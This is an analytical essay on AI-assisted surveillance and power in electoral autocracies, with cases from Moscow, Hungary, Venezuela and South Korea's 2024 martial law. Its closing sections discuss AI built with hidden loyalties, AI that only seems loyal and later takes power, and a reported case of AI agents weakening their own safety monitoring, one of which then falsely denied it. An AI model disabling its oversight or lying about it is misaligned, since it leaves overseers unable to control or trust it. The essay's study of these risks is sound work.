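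The outcomes differed much more than the features did. Amsterdam published its test results, learned that SlimmeCheck performed worse than the existing method, and shut it down. Nobody in Xinjiang could force the police to do the same. Democracies do not always correct themselves. The use of Flock and the British vans has continued to expand, though outside auditors could at least examine the vans.

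### Moscow's metro

Moscow's Sfera is the only one of the six from an electoral autocracy. The city had about 230,000 cameras in 2024, a third of them connected to facial recognition, according to *Surveillance of the population*, by the EU asylum agency EUAA. Police were using facial recognition to track a protester in 2019, before Moscow opened its metro payment service, Face Pay, in October 2021. This conflicts with Sania and colleagues' description of Sfera as a payment system that the authorities later turned against dissenters.

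Nikolai Glukhin, a protester in Russia, travelled on the metro with a life-size cutout of a political prisoner. Police found a video of the journey online, traced him and detained him in a metro carriage. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights (2023) ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia has refused to comply with such rulings.

Police then began to use the system before protests as well as after. For *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, police increasingly detained people on public holidays and other days when they might protest. In *The stalker state* (2023), OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors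 political arrests, counted at least 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters, including 141 preventive detentions.

According to court papers quoted by OVD-Info, an operator told police at 19:44 on 30 September 2022 that a man on the Sfera list was passing through a station entrance. Officers detained him on the platform two minutes later. He had been on the list since 21 September, the day Putin announced a partial military mobilisation. OVD-Info knows of no trial court that ruled such a detention illegal.

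Police can also use the same system to enforce military call-ups. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Drafts* (2025) reports that enlistment offices flag men who contest their call-up in court as if they were draft dodgers. According to a rights group, police used the system to detain a 19-year-old in the metro and took him to a centre holding about 20 others.

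These cases prove that Russia uses facial recognition against opponents, but not that the technology explains the decline in protest. Since 2022 Russians have also faced long prison sentences for criticising the war, and many of the most active opponents have left the country. Sfera makes it easier to find a person, but it still depends on officers willing to go to the station platform and judges willing to approve their actions.

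### Hungary's law and merged data in the United States

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban events such as Budapest Pride and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Viktor Orbán's government said the law protected children. On 28 June, Pride went ahead with the support of Budapest's mayor, and roughly 100,000 or more people marched. Police later announced they would not fine attendees, but prosecutors charged the mayor.

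The threat of identification failed to keep people at home. Even if software had identified thousands of marchers, the government would have had to fine them less than a year before an election. A small protest might have gone differently, because each participant would have run a greater risk and the fines would have angered fewer voters.

In the United States, the main change is that the government has been merging records that separate agencies used to control. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data with one another and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to cut duplication and detect fraud and overpayments. The problem is real, since Congress's auditors estimated improper federal payments at about $162 billion in 2024.

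The government has also used shared data for immigration enforcement. In April 2025 the tax agency, the IRS, agreed to give immigration officials the addresses of people they were seeking to deport. The administration said the law allowed this for criminal investigations. One federal judge declined to block the agreement in May, but another halted the transfers in November. The Department of Homeland Security also linked citizenship records to Social Security data so that states could look for non-citizens on their voter rolls. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724. Officials in Travis County found that about a quarter of the voters flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship.

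Most of this is ordinary database matching rather than AI, and none of it shows that the government is searching for political opponents. The danger is that a president could later order a list of opponents, and a few people could compile it from the merged records. If agencies kept their records separate, the president would need the cooperation of officials in each one.

### The calibration dilemma

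All these systems make mistakes, which can harm a ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any system for predicting threats creates a "calibration dilemma", because someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system flags them. If the threshold is low, the system flags many harmless people as threats, and their treatment may provoke a backlash, but if it is high, the system misses real opponents.

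The dilemma is severe because organisers are rare. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising against the government. A system catches 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It finds 990 organisers, but it also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 people, which is 99,990. Only about one in a hundred of those flagged is an organiser. In general, the share of flagged people who are organisers is

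$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}$$

where $b$ is the share of organisers in the population, $s$ is the share of organisers that the system catches and $f$ is the share of harmless people it flags. Because $b$ is only 0.0001 in this example, even a small $f$ swamps the result. A higher threshold reduces the false positives but lets more organisers escape, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
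|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Medium (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 900 | 100 | 9,999 | 8% |
| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 38% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more data and better engineering will not remove the problem, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt and officials manipulate the figures. Some error will remain, but a better model could both miss fewer organisers and flag fewer harmless people. For half of its flags to be correct, a system that catches 99% of organisers would have to flag only about one harmless person in 10,000, instead of one in 100.

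Recognising a face from a list, as Sfera does, may be achievable, since an officer can check the person's identity on the spot. Predicting who will organise the next protest is harder, because the government has few past cases to learn from and the person may not have decided yet.

Follow-up checks weaken the argument further. Suppose a second check keeps 95% of the real organisers and clears 99% of the harmless people. About 940 organisers and 1,000 harmless people would remain, so nearly half would be organisers. At an hour each, checking the 100,980 people first flagged would occupy about 56 officers for a year. An AI system that reads messages could do much of this work for less, and the people it cleared might never know they had been checked. But the second check can be this accurate only if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. If both rely on the same data, a student who reads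 opposition websites for an essay may be flagged by both.

Police also have to be willing to correct a mistake. The International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists* describes such a case. Moscow police stopped a journalist named Ivanov because the facial recognition system Sfera had flagged him, and they held him for several hours without knowing why it had. His outlet found that the system's picture of him came from the outlet's own post about his release after an earlier detention while covering a protest.

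A ruler who mainly wants to frighten people may not mind so many false positives. In the example, an organiser has a 99% chance of being flagged and a harmless person only a 1% chance, so organising is still very risky even though nearly everyone flagged is innocent. Experiments and a national survey in China indicated that digital surveillance does reduce political participation, according to a summary of a talk by Xu in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). However, Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* argues that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more compliant at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk.

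Intimidation also works less well if the government punishes everyone it flags, because the 99,990 innocent people among them have friends and relatives who see them wrongly punished. A government can more easily accept such errors when they fall on a minority with little political influence, as in Xinjiang. In an electoral autocracy many of the victims can vote, so the ruler has more reason to keep the threshold high or the punishment mild. Preventive detentions in Moscow that last only hours fit this pattern.

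Anastasopoulos and Lian think that governments often swing between repressing too much and repressing too little, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their example is China's Covid policy, which local officials enforced rigidly for nearly three years before the government abruptly relaxed it in December 2022, after nationwide protests. This is weak evidence about AI, because the government was trying to control a virus, not predict dissent, and it had economic reasons to change course. But the example shows how local officials can make errors worse. If their superiors punish them for every protest and seldom for detaining the wrong person, they will set the threshold for detention too low.

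### What activists gain

Opponents can use new technology too. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that AI helps activists organise, resist and hold governments accountable, but also gives security forces greater scale, speed and efficiency. On the index they use, average digital repression worldwide rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They also point to Hungary, where new channels outside state-controlled media helped expose corruption, and to Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters with smartphones and social media forced leaders from office.

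These examples are better evidence about phones and social media than about AI. Activists can use AI to search leaked contracts, translate testimony or edit video, which may help a small group without staff a great deal. But as in Dragu and Lupu's model, the government may gain more by using the same technology to stop opponents early. Exposing corruption is less vulnerable to this than planning a protest, because police can detain people before they march, but surveillance cannot undo a leak that millions of people have already seen.

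## How electoral autocracies have lost power

Hungary's ruling party had captured the courts, most of the media and much of the advertising market, but it still lost the April 2026 election. Political scientists disagree about how unusual such a democratic recovery is, mainly because they define recovery differently.

### How often countries recover

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, searched V-Dem's scores since 1900 for democratic turnarounds, which they later called U-turns. Autocratisation here means any substantial move away from democracy, so it includes coups and foreign occupation as well as backsliding. An episode of autocratisation starts when a country's Electoral Democracy Index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total fall reaches 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1. If a rise of at least the same size starts within five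 years of the end of the fall, the fall and the rise together count as a turnaround.

These rules classify some cases oddly. They count Argentina after its 1930 coup as a turnaround, although its score fell from 0.5 to 0.11 and recovered only to 0.28. They exclude the country's return to democracy in 1983 because six years passed between the end of the fall and the start of the recovery.

Nord and colleagues found 98 turnarounds among 204 finished episodes (48%). Including the 40 episodes still going on at the end of 2022 lowers the share to 40%. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 finished episodes (70%) have ended in a turnaround, compared with 42% before. But counting only finished episodes favours recoveries, because a quick recovery finishes an episode while slow erosion leaves it open. The 40 open episodes all belong to the recent period, and including them would put its share at 37% if none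 ends in a turnaround and 84% if all do. The published article, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), extends the data to 2023 and gives slightly higher shares, 52% overall and 73% for the last 30 years.

A turnaround also need not end in democracy. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) found that 68 turnarounds brought a country back to roughly its earlier score, but 36 of those countries were not democracies before or after. They also found that, since 1994, nearly 90% of the countries that returned to democracy have failed to keep their regained level for five years. The two that did, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The test is demanding, since a country could slip a little and still hold fair elections, but the results show that many turnarounds occur in unstable systems and do not last.

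Countries also seem more likely to recover if they reverse the decline early. According to *U-turns*, a 2025 V-Dem policy brief, successful recoveries began on average within six years of the first decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that had broken down had returned to its earlier level after more than ten years of autocratisation, and the brief calls such a recovery "close to impossible". Hungary had been backsliding for 16 years when Viktor Orbán lost, so V-Dem's scores for the years after the election will test that claim.

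### The campaign of 2026

International observers reported in ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) that Hungarians had a genuine choice but that the parties did not compete on equal terms. In 2024 parliament had redrawn more than a third of the districts without an independent commission, taking two seats from Budapest. It had also abolished limits on campaign spending. A 2022 amendment took away the vote of National Election Commission members sent by parties without a group in parliament, including Tisza, the main challenger. The commission refused on technical grounds to consider half of the complaints it received before the election.

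State television also favoured the government. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), the report of the Council of Europe's observers, states that the government received about 43% of news airtime on the public channel M1 and its party, Fidesz, another 22%, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. Tisza received 29%, most of it negative. Fidesz and its allies also put out a great many AI-generated videos.

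Fidesz had tilted almost everything before the vote in its own favor, but it did not rig the count. Observers rated voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited and found nearly all the counts transparent.

Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, was a former Fidesz official. He broke with the party in February 2024, after Hungary's president pardoned a man convicted of covering up child sexual abuse at a state institution. He then released a recording in which his wife at the time, a former justice minister, discussed government interference in a corruption case. Fidesz had beaten earlier opponents by portraying them as agents of a foreign liberal elite. *Hungary's new opportunity for democracy*, by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, argues that this attack could not work against a conservative who knew the system from inside. Several older opposition parties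 also chose not to field national lists, to avoid splitting the vote.

Magyar campaigned hardest where Fidesz was strongest. In rural districts, according to Ésik, local radio broadcast government propaganda, party bosses controlled public-works jobs, and people kept their politics to themselves. Then Tisza signs began to appear in the windows of ordinary homes, and people who disliked the government learned that their neighbours did too. Tisza won nearly every district in two north-eastern counties that had been Fidesz strongholds. Television news had also threatened Peru's regime by showing people who disliked it that others did too.

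Ésik is an activist as well as a lawyer, and he infers what rural voters were thinking largely from how they voted. *Elections in Hungary*, by the Polish research institute OSW, found that turnout rose most in districts where Tisza already expected to do well, so new voters there may have mattered as much as silent rural ones. Fidesz's list vote also fell, from roughly 3.1 million in 2022 to a little over 2.4 million. Tisza won almost 3.4 million, on a record turnout of 79.56%.

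### How the winner's bonus changed sides

Orbán conceded at about ten o'clock on election night. The early count gave Tisza 138 seats and Fidesz 55. Officials then added postal votes, votes cast at embassies and the votes of people who were away from home, and Tisza overtook Fidesz in three more districts. Postal voters, about 84% of whom chose Fidesz, won Orbán's party one extra list seat. Hispán gives the official result:

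| Party | Share of list vote | District seats | List seats | Total | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.2% | 96 | 45 | 141 | 70.9% |
| Fidesz and Christian Democrats | 38.6% | 10 | 42 | 52 | 26.1% |
| Mi Hazánk (far right) | 5.6% | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3.0% |

If these three parties had divided all 199 seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109, a comfortable majority but far short of the 133 needed to change the constitution. Its other 32 seats came from the districts, where it won 96 of 106, as many as Fidesz had won in 2014. The list seats offset this only slightly, with Tisza receiving 45 of the 93 when a proportional share would have been about 51.

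Fidesz had written an electoral law that rewards whichever party comes first, and had come first in every parliamentary election since. Such a law protects a government only while its opponents are divided or less popular. To stay in power after becoming unpopular, a ruler would have needed a dishonest count or a law that favoured his party by name, and either would have been much harder to defend as normal democratic practice.

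### Insiders who spoke out

In the last weeks of the campaign, two men from the security services spoke publicly. Bence Szabó, a former police captain, gave a 90-minute interview to the investigative news site Direkt36. According to Ésik, he described how Hungary's domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit informers inside Tisza. To hide the operation, the service had two of the party's IT specialists investigated on spurious grounds by an elite police unit that handles child pornography. Two days later, one of the specialists described in an interview how he had misled his interrogators.

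The second man, Szilveszter Pálinkás, was an army captain who had studied at the British military academy Sandhurst with Orbán's son Gáspár. He told the press that Gáspár had proposed a Hungarian military operation in Chad to protect Christians there, and had suggested that losing half the soldiers would be acceptable.

These interviews probably did not decide the election, since independent polls had shown support for Tisza rising for months. The interviews came just before the American vice-president, JD Vance, visited Budapest to support Orbán, and Ésik thinks they overshadowed the visit. They matter more as evidence that Orbán's government depended on people who could expose it. The operation against Tisza needed police officers to open a false case, and any of those officers could later describe it. Magyar had been a more damaging defector than either man, because he gave dissatisfied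 Fidesz voters someone to vote for.

### What the new government undid

Parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May 2026. Five days later his government ended the state of danger, under which Orbán had ruled partly by decree since 2022. Parliament cancelled Hungary's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court and, on 15 June, limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The government introduced bills to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which had investigated journalists and civil society groups, and to put public broadcasting under a committee with balanced representation.

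Orbán's appointees were harder to deal with. President Tamás Sulyok's term ran until 2029, and Magyar called him Orbán's puppet. On 13 July parliament amended the constitution to remove him, and Sulyok signed the amendment himself, according to Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026). The same package set age limits for constitutional judges and restricted how long anyone can sit in parliament (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria*, reports that Magyar now wanted an entirely new constitution.

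Poland's new government lacked a two-thirds majority after the 2023 election and could not override a president allied with the old ruling party, who used his veto and the constitutional court to obstruct its reforms. Magyar could get past such obstacles, but only by using his two-thirds majority as Orbán had. Fidesz had changed judges' retirement age to remove them, and Tisza also set age limits. Hispán warns the new majority against "replacing one majoritarian practice with another" and recommends that it consult the opposition and avoid arbitrary dismissals. Zambia's experience gives the warning some support. According to Bianchi and colleagues, President Hakainde Hichilema won in 2021 on a promise to restore democracy, began with reforms and then obstructed opposition parties himself.

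### Was Hungary an autocracy?

Orbán's defeat and prompt concession strengthened an old objection, that Hungary had been a democracy with an overbearing government all along. The political scientist Adam Przeworski once defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections, and Fidesz lost one. The opposition also won by almost 15 percentage points and took two thirds of the seats, so the obstacles in its way can't have been as great as critics had claimed.

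CIVICUS draws the opposite conclusion from Orbán's concession, arguing that it showed Hungary had not yet become a hardened regime such as Russia or Belarus. In an electoral autocracy, it argues, elections are distorted but voters can still change the government. Earlier defeats support this. Mexico's PRI lost in 2000, and rulers in Zambia and Kenya lost unfair elections. Levitsky and Way's concept of competitive authoritarianism allows for such defeats.

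Both views allow for this result, so it cannot show which is right. The conditions before the vote are better evidence, and they support the second view. Observers documented biased state television, public money spent on party messages and an election commission that mostly ruled in the government's favour. But nobody has measured how many votes these advantages were worth, and on a level field Tisza might have won by 16 points or by 20. Hungary is at the mild end of electoral autocracy, where rulers count the votes honestly and rarely jail opponents, so its election is weak evidence of how a harsher regime would respond to losing.

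Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), written with other Hungarian monitoring groups, explains the collapse in a way that fits Guriev and Treisman's informational autocracy. The report says Orbán's system depended on continually showing that most people supported it. Once economic trouble had eroded that majority and the government could no longer hide the discontent, the system had little else to rely on.

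### Venezuela in July 2024

Venezuela's government barred the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado, from the presidential election of 28 July 2024, so Edmundo González stood in her place. After polls closed, each voting machine printed a tally sheet, and party witnesses collected copies. The electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner, with 51.95% of the vote to González's 43.18%, according to *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024) by MOE, a Colombian observer group. But the council published no results by polling station, and officials blamed a hack of its website.

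The opposition posted online the tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines. AP (2024) decoded almost 24,000 of them, from 79% of the machines, and counted 6.89 million votes for González out of 10.26 million. The official count, which included 97% of sheets, totaled 12.3 million votes. González would therefore have had about 56% of that total even if every vote missing from AP's count had gone to someone else.

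This calculation assumes that the sheets are genuine, and the government called them false. But Jennie Lincoln, who led the Carter Center's observers, pointed out that the ruling party's witnesses had the same information (CBS News), so the government could have published its own copies to prove its case. The electoral council had still not released results by polling station when the Carter Center (2025) issued its final report.

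Maduro stayed in power because the people who could have enforced the result did not. The supreme tribunal certified his victory, the military command declared its loyalty, and police arrested about 2,000 people in the crackdown that followed. González went into exile in Spain in September 2024, and Maduro began another term in January 2025.

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, rather than the candidate who had won the most votes in the 2024 election.

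### Why Orbán left and Maduro stayed

The two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause, but it can rule some out. Maduro lost by a wider margin than Orbán, so the size of the defeat does not explain why only Orbán conceded. Project Syndicate's *Why Orbán lost* (2026) argues that Orbán's system undermined itself, because giving contracts to loyal firms slowed growth and refusing outside oversight cost Hungary EU money. These economic problems may well explain why voters left him, but not why he conceded. Venezuela's economy had collapsed so badly that millions of people emigrated, yet Maduro stayed in power, because votes remove a ruler only if other people act on them.

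An honest record of the vote was not enough to protect the result in Venezuela, where fewer people had to cooperate to falsify it than in Hungary. Hungarian polling stations counted votes in front of party delegates, and election officials published the results within hours. To change the outcome, Orbán would have needed help from many local officials, or would have had to openly reject the published figures. In Venezuela, a few people at the electoral council could announce a total without any breakdown.

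The tally sheets also show the limits of leaks. In Peru, one videotape brought down Fujimori's already weakened government within weeks. Venezuela's opposition had far stronger evidence and published tally sheets from most of the country's voting machines, but the generals and judges ignored them. Hungary's insiders risked their careers to speak to journalists, but Hungarian soldiers never had to choose whether to defend a government that had lost an election.

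Outside pressure worked differently in the two cases. The EU had frozen billions of euros meant for Hungary, which hurt the economy but did not threaten Orbán personally. He had lost power in 2002 and won it back in 2010, so he had reason to think he could do so again. The United States had charged Maduro with drug trafficking in 2020, and it recognised González as the winner within days of the 2024 vote. Leaving office could mean prison for Maduro and some of the officials around him, which gave those officials a reason to keep him in power.

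## Whether AI could replace officials and soldiers

Nicolás Maduro lost an election in 2024 but stayed in office because generals, judges and police officers kept working for him. Every ruler needs such people, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this need if it surpassed top human experts at strategic planning, cyber attack, weapons design and public administration, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

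No army has robots that could replace its soldiers, so the argument is a forecast. But it depends on the claim that leaders are restrained by their need for human cooperation, which can be tested against the historical record. One test came on a night in December 2024, when South Korea's president declared martial law.

### How a ruler could need fewer people

A leader has to earn the loyalty of soldiers and officials and can lose it. An AI workforce could have singular loyalty, meaning that its designers build it to obey one person. Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure to make government AI follow the law instead, but they give several reasons why a leader might still get AI that obeys him. A head of state is usually the lawful commander of the armed forces, so he can reasonably ask for military AI that follows his orders. Designers might train a system to obey both the law and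 the commander without specifying which takes priority. In a war or an emergency, the government might also deploy the system before testing it properly.

The leader would not have to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But these small forces succeeded because the rest of the army chose to stand aside. A few hundred robots could seize a palace, but they would still have to deter the human soldiers in nearby barracks.

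Davidson and colleagues also worry about hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. They think a senior executive at an AI company is the person most likely to build in such a loyalty. If the company used AI to build its next models, the hidden loyalty might pass from one model to the next without other employees noticing. This endangers rulers as well as citizens, because a president's automated guards might obey the head of the firm that made them.

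The remaining risk is exclusive access, in which a few people control far better AI than anyone else has. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large a workforce this could mean. They cite a projection that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about $10^{23}$ calculations a second. Estimates of what a human brain does range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between

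$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}}=10^{6}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}}=10^{10}$$

copies at once, or between one million and ten billion workers. A range that wide is hardly a forecast, but even a million skilled workers who never sleep would be a great help to someone planning to take power. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow because leading models cost more and more to develop and companies will hold back the most dangerous abilities. Chief executives and heads of state could still demand those abilities for themselves.

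### Backsliding with cheap AI labour

The ruler of an electoral autocracy could benefit from AI long before robots can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often leave legal powers partly unused because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office can audit 500 of a country's 50,000 firms each year. With cheap AI labour, it could audit all of them and find real violations at thousands, and the government could then prosecute only the firms that finance the opposition. Leonid Kuchma's inspectors pressured opposition donors in Ukraine in much the same way. AI would let a government do this more thoroughly and with better evidence, making it harder for victims to show in court that they were targeted for political reasons.

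AI could also replace staff who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, as a former police captain did in Hungary. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about institutions meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. If a single automated system counted the votes, a ruler could falsify the result with help only from whoever controlled it, rather than from the many local officials Orbán would have needed.

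A leader with exclusive access to the best AI could also have it search the constitution for loopholes, draft laws that exploit them and plan the order in which to pass them. This would make autocratic legalism easier, though Viktor Orbán did it with human lawyers. If opponents had access to the same kind of AI, they could use it to spot the danger in a set of bills that look harmless one by one.

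In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how power could become concentrated without a coup. In this scenario, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates compete over handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar also said that extreme concentration of power would not be much of a concern if AI had stopped improving by the time of the interview. The scenario depends on AI that can do nearly all human work, so it is much more speculative than the tax office example.

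### Watching officials instead of replacing them

A ruler may not need to replace officials if AI can reveal which of them are disloyal. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. An official who dislikes an order can delay it, leak it or quietly fail to cooperate. But states are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI can combine and analyse records that used to be kept in separate systems. Leaders can then identify and punish suspected opponents in the civil service on a large scale.

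False positives are less of a problem here than in the search for protest organisers, because disloyal officials are more common and the punishment can be mild. Suppose 50 of a ministry's 1,000 officials would leak a document if they thought it revealed a crime. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 45 potential leakers and 95 loyal officials. About a third of those flagged would be potential leakers, compared with one in a hundred correctly flagged in the earlier example of a whole population. The minister could refuse all 140 a promotion, and few people outside the ministry would hear of it.

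Even inaccurate monitoring might deter officials. An official who knows that software logs every file she opens may decide not to look at the one that worries her. The public learns what a government is doing through the people Nagawa describes, so silencing them also affects what voters know. It is less clear how much of this is already happening. A government that punished many officials by mistake could lose competent staff and turn loyal people into enemies.

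### South Korea's six hours of martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. His opponents controlled the National Assembly and had blocked his budget and impeached his officials. His decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But the constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members vote to end martial law, so Yoon had to stop them from voting.

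The last column of this timeline is a judgement about what would probably have changed if machines that obeyed Yoon completely had replaced the soldiers and police.

| Time | What happened | With a fully obedient automated force |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law | No change |
| 22:46 | A colonel refuses to let troop helicopters into Seoul's airspace, the first of three refusals | Troops arrive before most lawmakers |
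| 23:04 | Police have closed the Assembly's gates, but lawmakers climb the fence | Far fewer lawmakers get in |
| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building, where staff block their way | Staff cannot hold them back |
| About 00:50 | Yoon orders two generals to drag the lawmakers out, and neither does so | The troops clear the chamber |
| 01:02 | 190 lawmakers vote unanimously to end martial law | No vote takes place |
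| 01:11 | Troops begin to withdraw | Troops stay until Yoon recalls them |
| 04:30 | The cabinet ends martial law | Yoon decides when it ends |

The vote would have failed if about 40 fewer lawmakers had reached the chamber, so the helicopters' late arrival may have mattered more than anything that happened inside the building. According to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused clearance because the unit would not explain the purpose of the flight, and the helicopters reached the Assembly only at 23:40. Other accounts suggest he mattered less. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul newspaper, reports a wait of just 12 minutes for clearance, and The Asia Business Daily quotes a claim that troops arrived 48 minutes late because a unit expected a cancellation and neglected its preparations. An automated force would have removed all these causes of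 delay, whether conscience, procedure or carelessness.

Security footage described by The Manila Times (2024) showed parliamentary staff inside the building using sofas and fire extinguishers against soldiers with assault rifles and night-vision goggles. The staff's resistance worked only because the soldiers held back. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the soldiers avoiding violence against civilians and backing down when legislators told them the result of the vote. At least one young soldier bowed in apology as he left.

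Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the army's special forces, told lawmakers that Yoon had phoned him and ordered him to "drag out the people inside" (The Korea Times, 2025). Kwak says he did not carry out the order. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, denied that anyone had given it, but the Constitutional Court found that Yoon had (verdict translated in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*).

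Yoon also sent troops to the National Election Commission, claiming that fraud had cost his party the April election. A lawmaker's account in The Korea Times (2024) alleges that a superior beat a major who objected to these orders and forced him onto a bus to the commission. Once there, soldiers who thought their orders were illegal stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, and nobody removed the servers. Other units obeyed. The court found that troops at the commission's headquarters confiscated the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems.

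### How far to trust the accounts of refusal

Everyone involved that night had a strong reason to say afterwards that he had been slow to obey. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he had decided not to carry out an order to arrest lawmakers (Financial News, 2025). But he had also ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly after the president called him six times. The Constitutional Court removed him for carrying out orders that he clearly knew were unlawful (Star Tribune, *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*), and a criminal court sentenced him to 12 years in prison (Just Security).

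Colonel Cho Sung-hyun is a more doubtful case. I-CONnect counts him among the hidden heroes of the crisis because he told his troops to wait and not cross Seogang Bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. In 2026, however, special prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection by helping to deploy troops to the Assembly. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports their argument that his conduct could not count as refusing orders. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports evidence that he told the waiting units to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons. He could have meant to prevent bloodshed, to prepare to remove the lawmakers, or both.

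The Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses, and its unanimous verdict is better evidence than any single officer's story. It credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties only passively. Most of these soldiers and police were slow rather than openly defiant. This supports Davidson and colleagues' premise, and such reluctance would be hard to build into a machine. Soldiers could gain the lawmakers an hour without being sure that the order was illegal, because confusion, fear of a later trial or unwillingness to hurt anyone was enough to slow them down.

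The vote had no effect until other people accepted it. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution, as I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out. Yoon took more than three hours to give in. Weeks later he used his security service to resist arrest. Police arrested him in January 2025, but automated guards might have held them off indefinitely. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for crimes that included resisting arrest. Yoon has appealed against a separate life sentence for rebellion, according to Kim (2026) in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.

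Others had obeyed Yoon earlier. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court sentenced him to 23 years in prison for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). His government also seems to have tried to choose its officers carefully. Prosecutors allege that military counterintelligence compiled a blacklist in 2024 to deny promotion to generals who opposed martial law (Financial News, 2026). The plan assumed that Kwak, the special forces commander, would keep his post, but he then failed to clear the chamber.

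If the allegation is true, it illustrates Nagawa's point that leaders cannot fully observe what their subordinates think. AI that read officers' messages might have found other doubters but missed Kwak, who may not have known what he would do until Yoon called him.

South Korea had been a democracy for 37 years, and many people remembered the army's massacre of protesters in Gwangju in 1980. Officers in an electoral autocracy may be less likely to hesitate, because the ruler has chosen them for years. Venezuela's commanders stood by Maduro about four months before Yoon's attempt. Automation would therefore make the most difference in democracies and in regimes already losing control, where soldiers might otherwise refuse orders.

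### Whether AI would obey

The scenarios of singular loyalty assume that AI systems do what their owner wants, which current systems do not always do. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought the agents might merely have been too persistent in their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. A ruler whose AI guards behaved like this could not be sure what they would do in a crisis or whether their reports were true.

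This unreliability is a good reason for a cautious ruler to keep human soldiers, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. An agent that ignores a restriction to finish its task is unreliable in a different way from a soldier who refuses to hurt protesters. If the task is to clear a building, too much persistence could make matters worse. Davidson and colleagues add that someone might stage a coup with AI that only seemed loyal. The coup could succeed at first, and the systems might then take power themselves. Unreliability would deter a leader from relying on AI only if he noticed it and thought the risk too great.

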